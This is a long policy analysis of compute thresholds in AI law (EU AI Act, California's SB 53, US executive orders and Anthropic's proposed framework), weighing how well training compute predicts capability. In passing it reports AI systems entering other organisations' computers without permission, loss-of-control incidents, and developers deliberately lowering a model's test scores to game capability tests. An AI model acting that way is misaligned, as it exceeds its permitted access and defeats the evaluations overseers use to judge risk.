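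None of these obstacles involves training compute. The harm test would have excluded the breach even with a threshold of 10^25 or no threshold at all. The California Governor's press release on the state's review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting among the proposals but no change to the compute threshold, and the longer list by CalMatters doesn't include one either. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the new reporting rule as covering any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The state would need that change to cover an incident like this one.

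Senator Wiener, the law's author, evidently didn't see the compute threshold as the obstacle, which is a further reason to doubt that it was. He told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26, so he must think that at least one of the models involved exceeded it. However, he has an interest in defending his bill and probably hasn't seen OpenAI's figures.

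McCandlish could still be right that the 10^26 threshold alone would have excluded the breach. A critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed the compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. If both were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have applied even if people had been hurt. After OpenAI's disclosure, incidents became public in which Anthropic's systems entered other organisations' computers without permission. Some of these may also have involved models that SB 53 doesn't cover, since many Claude models are below the threshold.

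The compute threshold would matter more if California adopted the review's proposals. The harm test now excludes nearly every incident, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If the Legislature drops the harm test but keeps the definition of a frontier model, a company could lose control of a highly capable model and owe the state no report because efficient training had kept the model below the compute threshold.

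### How well 10^25 picks out its targets

The AI Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By that standard, the European threshold covers too many models, and the excess is growing.

Six of the models on the mid-2025 list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25: Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, the first Mistral Large, Zhipu's GLM-4, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. None was among the world's best by 2025. Inflection-2's developer reported exactly 10^25, and the EU AI Act's threshold applies only above that number. Several of the others may not exceed it either, because the estimates could be wrong. The Act would still presume that any new model slightly above the threshold has systemic risk.

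Kumar and Manning's median forecasts suggest about 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, of which about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. For 2028 they suggest 48 new models, still with only about 15 in that range. So about half of the newly covered models in 2026, and more than two-thirds in 2028, would use less than a tenth of the training compute of the largest.

However, small models aren't necessarily weak. If Sacks is right about 10^27, many of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less than a tenth of the compute of the largest, and some of them were at the frontier. The forecast therefore overstates the share of models that the EU covers without good reason, but nobody can calculate by how much from public data.

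There is less evidence that 10^25 misses important models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below it. These are strong for their size, but OpenAI sold each of them alongside a larger and more capable model. For 2026, McCandlish expects that a 10^25 threshold would cover more Claude models, which implies that at least some of those below 10^26 are above 10^25. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a leading model with less than 10^25 operations.

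### How well 10^26 picks out its targets

The 10^26 threshold has caught hardly any models that weren't at the frontier. Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all among the most capable models in the world when they came out. Older models will accumulate above the line, as they do in Europe, but this burdens developers less in California because the main duty for each model is a report at its release.

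The 10^26 threshold fails because it leaves out leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 and probably GPT-5 are below it, and Anthropic says the same of most of its 2026 Claude models. Epoch AI has no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows whether those models exceed it. Biden's officials did not plan to leave out so many models, since they had expected the next generation of leading models to exceed 10^26.

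If Biden's order had survived, xAI would have had to report on Grok-3 while still planning the training run. Anthropic could have released several of its best 2026 models without reporting them to the Commerce Department, but it would still have had to report any large computing cluster it possessed.

SB 53 identifies companies better than it identifies models, because a single training run above 10^26 brings a developer under the law, and the companies with the strongest models have very large computing budgets. Its gap is in reporting on individual models, which some companies have so far done voluntarily. Anthropic publishes system cards, long documents on a model's abilities and safety tests, and IT之家 cites figures from the cards for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

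## How well training compute indicates capability

Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds depends on the links from training compute to prediction error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk. The evidence that more compute lowers error is strong. The link from error to capability is weaker, and it is weakening further because developers now have several ways to improve a model with little or no training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known critique, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

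### What researchers have measured

Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's chart of 231 language models, which shows a clear trend of lower error in predicting text as training compute increases. They describe the correlation between compute and benchmark scores as weak, even when scores are averaged over many tasks, and they don't consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on any single task. This is a difficulty for laws that use compute thresholds to address catastrophic harm, because helping someone make a pathogen is closer to a single task than to an average of many.

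The most detailed recent measurement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind paid for the research. Comparing models across several years is difficult because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard. To get around this, the researchers took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted them all to one formula:

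score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has one difficulty number. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steep it is for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The fit uses no information about compute, so any relationship with compute that shows up afterwards isn't built in. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

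capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained four models of different sizes in the same way in each generation, so compute was the main thing that varied. The three values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, an average of about 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

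Compute clearly affects capability when a developer keeps its methods fixed, although this evidence comes from twelve models by one company. Regulators have to compare models from different companies and years, and across those models compute and capability are much less closely related. The table lists the capability scores alongside Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Model | Capability score | Estimated training compute |
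|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 5 × 10^26 |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | Probably below 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 2 × 10^25 |

Grok 4 probably used at least fifty times as much training compute as o4-mini. Grok 4 should therefore be about 0.66 points ahead if the two models' training methods were equally good, but the gap is 0.04. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 ranks first despite using less training compute than three of the models below it.

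The table exaggerates the problem somewhat. Several of the compute figures are rough guesses, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which OpenAI trained o4-mini to do. GPT-4.5, a large model without that training, might well beat o4-mini at other things. But it would take a very large correction to produce the ranking that compute alone predicts.

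*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods of predicting how AI agents will score on benchmarks. One method used a model's release date and its rating in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. It did about as well as the others without using any compute figure. Compute is still relevant, because models released later have usually been trained with more of it.

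No public study appears to have measured how closely training compute correlates with dangerous capabilities. Hooker cites research in which larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data. But these problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, and they are largely unrelated to the harms the thresholds are meant to prevent.

### Better algorithms

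The thresholds are fixed, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

Ho and colleagues estimate a faster rate. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 points a year. Dividing by k gives the equivalent change in the logarithm of compute:

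e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the value of k is uncertain. Using each Llama generation's own value of k gives central estimates of four, five and twenty times a year, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

| Yearly fall | October 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
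|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Fiftyfold | 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

The last row is not credible over three years, because it implies that about 1/400 of GPT-3's training compute would be enough to match a 10^26 model. The high estimates come from Llama 3.1, and the researchers distrust them. Their formula also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which they didn't have enough data to test. Even so, at the central rate, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model from October 2023 fell below 10^25 around February 2025, just as Grok-3 became the first model known to exceed 10^26.

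New models trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute therefore become more capable each year but fall further behind the frontier. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year, with roughly 0.30 coming from better algorithms and the other 0.25 from larger training runs. Models at the threshold gain only the 0.30 points from algorithms. As a result, models as capable as the ones that first worried lawmakers come to fall below the threshold. The gap between models at the threshold and the best models also grows by 0.25 points a year, so the threshold covers models that are increasingly weak relative to the frontier.

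A company's models can also improve a great deal without crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a new model every year and its algorithms improved at the frontier rate, its models would gain about 0.9 points in three years, almost as much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. SB 53 would not classify any of these models as frontier models. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, which suggests that something like this has happened.

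Defenders of compute thresholds reply that efficiency gains are available to everyone, and that developers have tended to use them to build bigger models. Erben and colleagues describe this as the industry trend. As long as it continues, the most capable models will mostly be large ones, even if smaller training runs can now achieve more than before.

This reply works better for the EU than for California. The AI Act's category is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, so it depends on how models compare with each other. SB 53 addresses catastrophic harm, and a model that could contribute to a catastrophe doesn't become safer because a better model exists, although it may do less harm once people have built defences against it.

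### Reasoning models

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's total training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind. Developers have since learned to get large gains from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in many steps before it answers.

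The clearest example is OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI compares with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

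On the capability scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. At the average value of k, a developer would need about 21 times as much training compute to gain those 0.51 points through compute alone. The multiple ranges from 13 to 70 across the three Llama generations. Training accounts for only part of the gain, because o1 also thinks for longer when someone uses it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's experimental reasoning model R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

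The European and Californian rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give every operation equal weight. An operation of reasoning training can add far more capability than one of pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

This particular mismatch may shrink. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, because it will soon take up much of a company's budget and can then grow only as fast as the budget does. By then it will add a lot to the compute total that the law counts, and each operation will probably bring less capability than before.

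Reasoning training also needs a good model to start from. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Researchers had previously needed models of around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. But the small models seem to lack the ability to reason across different subjects. Extensive pre-training still looks necessary for broad ability, which gives some support to the use of compute thresholds.

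### Compute spent after release

Reasoning models raise a harder problem, because users can make them more capable by using more compute for each answer. No training threshold includes this inference compute, which is the operations a finished model performs when someone uses it.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, worked out what this could do to the thresholds. Studies of the trade-off suggest that ten times more inference often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Counting in powers of ten, he suggests a rule of thumb:

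effective exponent = pre-training exponent + 0.7 × (powers of ten of extra inference)

A model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. The extra inference is four powers of ten, so the effective exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would therefore have the abilities of one above every general threshold, even though its own training compute is well below them.

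Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute on a single question is affordable. A model trained with 10^24 operations might have 100 billion parameters. Writing a 1,000-token answer then takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and 10,000 times as much is 2 × 10^18. An H100 chip running at 35 percent of its peak speed would need about an hour and a half, which costs roughly $3 at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. Chips often run less efficiently when generating text, so the cost could be several times higher. A person with one dangerous question could still afford it, though a company couldn't do so for millions of ordinary users.

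The main obstacle is that many methods plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal inference might gain nothing from most of it. Ord thought that developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. He also thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, which runs on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while remaining below that threshold.

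Extra inference helps most with long problems whose answers the model can check, such as proofs and computer programs. Finding software vulnerabilities is a good example, because the model can test whether an exploit works. Advice on growing a pathogen is much harder to check, because that takes a laboratory. Training compute thresholds are therefore probably less reliable indicators of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks than with biological weapons.

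Some consequences of inference scaling reduce risk. If a model needs 100 times the compute per answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen weights are also worth less, because the thief has to pay the higher running costs.

Legislators can't easily fix the gap by adding inference compute to the total. Ord explains that current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would regulate how an object is used. A developer couldn't know during training whether its model would cross the line, because that would depend on how customers later used it.

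Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic connects a Claude model to files, databases and other software, making it a much better programmer. Hooker adds that users can paste whole books into some models, including specialised biological material that the model never saw in training. Evaluators can test a model with tools and plenty of inference once it has crossed a threshold, but there may be no obligation to test a model that hasn't.

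### Distillation

A developer can also reduce training compute through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with only 3 percent of its training compute. Leading companies now use distillation routinely. Meta, for example, trained its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth.

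The legal totals generally leave out the teacher's training, so a small distilled model's total can be a poor guide to what it can do. The sixfold estimate above doesn't capture this effect because Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded distilled models. A company with access to a strong teacher can probably cut its compute faster than that estimate suggests.

Compute thresholds can still serve as an early warning, because a teacher model must be trained before its student. A new capability should therefore appear in a large model before it appears in a small one, and a regulator that studies the large model can learn what is coming. But this gives the regulator little information about who will end up with the capability. The teacher's developer may publish a safety framework and guard its weights, while a second company, perhaps in another country, trains a student on answers purchased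 from the teacher and releases it for anyone to download.

### Specialised models

Compute needs also vary by type of model. Hooker shows that the models with the largest training runs are nearly all language models, while notable models for vision, image generation and biology take far fewer operations to train. Each language added to a model increases the compute it needs, so a single threshold can penalise developers for supporting more languages.

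Biology is the most serious case. By her account, the protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the training compute of Biden's special threshold of 10^23 operations. That is still far below the general thresholds in the EU and California.

Hooker concluded that 10^23 might be too low, since xTrimoPGLM didn't seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models. She also found the threshold easy to avoid, because a developer could keep biological data below half of the training data. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, can work with biological sequences though it wasn't trained mainly on them.

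Defenders can fairly reply that the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds were not meant to find specialised models, and that such models need a rule of their own. Of the three rules, only the US executive order had one, and that order has been revoked.

### The first-filter defence

Hooker argues more generally that a model's size is a bad guide to its ability. Among her examples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. The average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

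These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count parameters and the laws count operations. Training a small model on a lot of text can take more operations than training a large one on little. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the 70-billion-parameter version, its training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3's, though GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Hooker also had a stake in the question. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* identifies her as the head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that builds language models, and Aya is one of its models.

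Her argument about prediction is better. Scaling laws predict a model's error in guessing the next word, but researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so no finding shows that 10^26 is the right threshold. The history of both thresholds supports her, since they reflect which models existed in 2023 rather than evidence about when models become dangerous.

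Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", further removed from risk than capability is, and argues against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability or compute thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators need both. On this view, compute is only a first filter, followed by tests of the model.

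*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that cost and compute may be the only usable criteria until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, and that making a developer register a harmless model does little damage.

If a compute threshold serves only as a first filter and the duty it triggers is light, over-inclusion is a minor problem because the developer of a weak model that crosses it loses little. Under-inclusion is a bigger problem because models below the threshold never get the second, more careful test. The filter is therefore useful only if the most capable models reliably exceed the threshold.

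In 2024 training compute seemed a safe guide to capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argued that "frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute". A year later GPT-5 led the capability ranking, although it was estimated to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic was reporting frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The argument still holds fairly well for the 10^25 threshold, since the models known or believed to fall below it are mostly smaller versions of stronger ones. The 10^26 threshold has largely stopped identifying individual frontier models, though it still identifies most of the companies that build them.

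Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that the thresholds themselves give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. The effect is probably small in California, where complying is cheap compared with training. The EU imposes heavier duties, so a company planning a run just above 10^25 has more reason to keep it below that threshold.

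## Proposals to lower, supplement or replace the thresholds

The 10^26 threshold now misses many leading models, and people disagree about how to fix this. Anthropic would lower the number, but only for large companies. Other proposals would regulate developers by size, test what each model can do, or let a regulator adjust the threshold as the technology changes. The federal bills of 2026 mix these approaches.

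### Anthropic's threshold of 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower number in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations from June 2026 written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have duties only if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

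The duties are heavier than SB 53's. A covered developer would publish a safety framework and certify every year that it had complied. Every six months it would report on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of that report. Anthropic also lists ways for a government agency to stop a developer from releasing more models until the developer corrects a violation.

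Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring in the Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and similar models from other companies. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, the rule would cover about three times as many models as a 10^26 threshold, minus those whose developers are too small for it to apply.

Anthropic isn't quite consistent about smaller models from large companies. The six-monthly report in its framework covers every model that the developer offers to outside users, including small distilled ones. But *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's post summarising the framework, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The framework's version is better because a compute threshold is especially likely to miss distilled models.

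If algorithms keep improving, they would soon offset a tenfold cut in the threshold. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 15 months, or in about 25 months at a threefold rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Until then, it would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. The framework also doesn't specify which computation counts towards the total, so the uncertainty over synthetic data in SB 53 would also apply to the new threshold.

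### Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks argued that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller firms and independent developers with costs that well-funded companies could absorb more easily. EconoTimes, which reported his remarks, doesn't mention the condition on revenue and spending.

That condition resolves most of the objection. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $15 million. A start-up could train such a model, earn $50 million a year from it and have no duties. Its spending alone would bring it under the rules only if it exceeded $1 billion a year, enough for more than sixty such runs. Inflection AI, whose Inflection-2 took about 10^25 operations in 2023, would very likely have been exempt.

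Sacks was responding to a newer appeal for federal legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The appeal was probably the essay that thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which Amodei sets out a five-part legislative plan. Sacks would have a much better case if Amodei had dropped the size condition by then, but there is no sign in the coverage that he had.

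Sacks's complaint about less capable systems is stronger, because the size condition exempts small developers but not large ones with mediocre models. In September he had already objected to evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier", in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and trains a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 operations would need an independent evaluator, just as OpenAI would.

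Anthropic's proposal partly limits this burden. A developer would need a system card for a new model only if the model was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than the developer's earlier covered models, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. But because the comparison is with the developer's own models rather than the best in the world, a company far behind the frontier would still need a new card each time it made a material gain in one of those areas.

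Fixed costs would also be a larger burden for the smallest covered companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of AI revenue at a company with $500 million of such revenue, but 0.1 percent at one with $10 billion. So the proposal could favour the largest developers over medium-sized ones, which is a narrower problem than the one Sacks described.

Since at least October 2025, he has accused Anthropic of seeking rules that hurt its competitors. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he called the company's support for state laws a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.

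The choice of 10^25 is weak evidence for Sacks's charge. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, as it believes, the 10^26 threshold already favours it, because competitors' models exceed the threshold and many of Anthropic's don't. Lowering the threshold would remove that advantage. However, Anthropic already publishes system cards, so new publication duties would burden it less than they would burden a company that publishes little.

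### Regulating the company

A law could also cover all AI developers above a certain size, rather than individual models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, made the main case for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on entity-based regulation. They argued that training compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and that many risks come from how a company operates, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally.

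Some of the duties proposed in 2026 can only apply to a company. According to Wiblin, the experts advising California want developers to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. The share is measured across the whole company, so the training compute of a single model is not relevant to it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly propose defining levels of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies above those levels an incentive to move resources to safer work.

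These ideas still use compute, but to measure what a company is doing instead of how capable its model is. AI research is hard to define, and Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to get around the cap. For example, a company might describe a thousand AI agents improving its training code as ordinary software maintenance.

A company's size is easier to establish than its models' abilities, because a developer knows its previous year's revenue before it starts training. But a law must specify which revenue counts. SB 53 uses the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, so Saudi Aramco, which earns nearly all its money from oil, would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run above 10^26. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, which would probably exempt Aramco unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

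But "AI-derived" isn't a standard category in company accounts. NVIDIA has trained at least one model above 10^25 operations and earns most of its money from chips that other companies use for AI. Whether it meets the revenue condition would depend on whether chip sales count, though it might well be covered anyway because of its research spending. Google would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI features in search. An agency could settle such questions with detailed rules, but those rules would make the test more complicated.

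SB 53's revenue test exempts well-funded companies from the heavier duties if they don't sell much yet. A test based on research spending avoids this problem. A company that raised $5 billion and spent $2 billion a year on research would meet Anthropic's spending condition before it had any customers.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, contains a longer list of signs that a company is large:

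- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion of capital raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products and services;
- training with more than 10^26 operations, or a different number set by a commission;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

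The measure also requires the company to develop or control systems at the frontier. A long list of thresholds makes it harder for a developer to stay under all of them, but it also adds figures that someone has to check. A private company's valuation is partly a matter of opinion and can double in one funding round without any change to its models.

The main argument against company-based rules is that small companies can build dangerous models. California's 2025 expert report made this point using DeepSeek as an example, and the veto of SB 1047 rested partly on the same concern. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the experts wanted lawmakers to consider a model's size along with evaluations of its risks and its "downstream footprint", meaning how widely people use it. The EU's criteria for designating a model already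 include its number of business users.

SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that the compute threshold already covers, so it doesn't regulate companies in the way Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. If California instead used revenue or spending to decide which companies are covered, and applied the duties to all of their models, Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for each Claude release, whatever its training compute. Nothing would change for DeepSeek and other companies below the revenue line, since the law already exempts most of their models.

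### Testing what a model can do

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 uses cyber capabilities rather than compute to identify "covered frontier models". As the Congressional Research Service explains, it directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of those capabilities to determine which AI systems qualify. Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine them before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get access.

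The order did not define "covered frontier model" and gave the agencies until 1 August to do so. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency. No definition appears to be public. The agencies may have finished one and kept it secret along with the benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether they missed the deadline or which models the government has examined.

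Biden's 2023 order filled a similar gap with an interim compute threshold, so developers knew from the start what to report. Trump's order contains no interim test.

In practice the government chose models one at a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The paper calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls made Anthropic's two models unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. Export controls are an older and stronger power than the voluntary order officials had signed ten days before the models became unavailable.

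A capability test addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds because it can identify a dangerous model regardless of how much compute its training used. This includes distilled models and models that perform well only with a lot of inference compute. Testers can also give the model tools, as its users would.

The test needs a list of models to examine, though, and the order relies on developers to come forward. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. A mandatory test would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the government can't test every model and would need an easily measured criterion, such as training compute or company size, to choose among them.

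The order's test also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The test result comes after training, too late for precautions such as protecting the weights from theft during the run.

Heim and Koessler warned that developers could also game the test by lowering a model's score. Keeping the benchmark secret makes this harder, since developers can't train a model to fail questions they haven't seen, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the benchmark.

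Companies that favour testing haven't designed the tests. OpenAI published its plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on its threshold definitions, its measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to develop most of these.

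Anthropic's draft bill, which the press obtained in the autumn, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An independent evaluator who saw such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

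Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This objection is overstated, because the threshold applies only to blocking a model, and evaluators would still examine models below it. The bill's harm figures are close to those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but in SB 53 they mostly determine what a company must write about. They are much more demanding as a condition for blocking a model, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the harm was imminent. The damage done by the Hugging Face breach would not have been enough to meet the test.

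thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints a reply by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the parts overriding state laws. thezvi thought its terms too weak to justify displacing those laws at all.

### Letting the threshold move

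A simpler option would be to keep compute as the measure and update the threshold from time to time. The European Commission can already do this but hasn't, while California's Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature on changes.

In the United States, opponents of AI rules have objected to thresholds that regulators can change. To reassure critics of SB 1047, a 2024 California Assembly analysis noted that only the Legislature could change the bill's $100 million cost threshold. A year later, according to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, that bill's sponsors removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's definitions, one of several changes meant to address opposition. In 2026 the FRONTIER Act drew the same complaint. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi recounts an early reading of the bill that accepted it wouldn't end open-source AI but still called it awful because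 the regulator could change the thresholds.

thezvi thinks no bill that addresses catastrophic risk could satisfy these critics, since it would have to restrict nobody under any circumstances. That seems a little unfair to the narrower point about thresholds. A start-up that is exempt today may reasonably care about who could end the exemption, and how quickly. Anthropic's framework would pair the agency's power with procedural and judicial safeguards, and a law could go further by letting the agency change the compute figure while only Congress could lower the revenue floor.

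A formula would take the decision away from the regulator. SB 1047 used one for its dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation each year from 2026, according to the text in AGORA. A formula for compute requires first deciding what the law is trying to hold constant.

To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Starting from 10^25 operations in June 2026, a sixfold yearly fall would bring it to 2.8 × 10^23 by June 2028, less than was used to train GPT-3. Such a run costs about $400,000 at the rental price used above, within reach of many university groups. A threefold yearly fall would bring the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24, or about $1.6 million. A falling threshold would therefore need a condition on developer size to avoid covering many small developers. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly fall range from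 none to fiftyfold, so a formula written into law could be badly wrong within two years.

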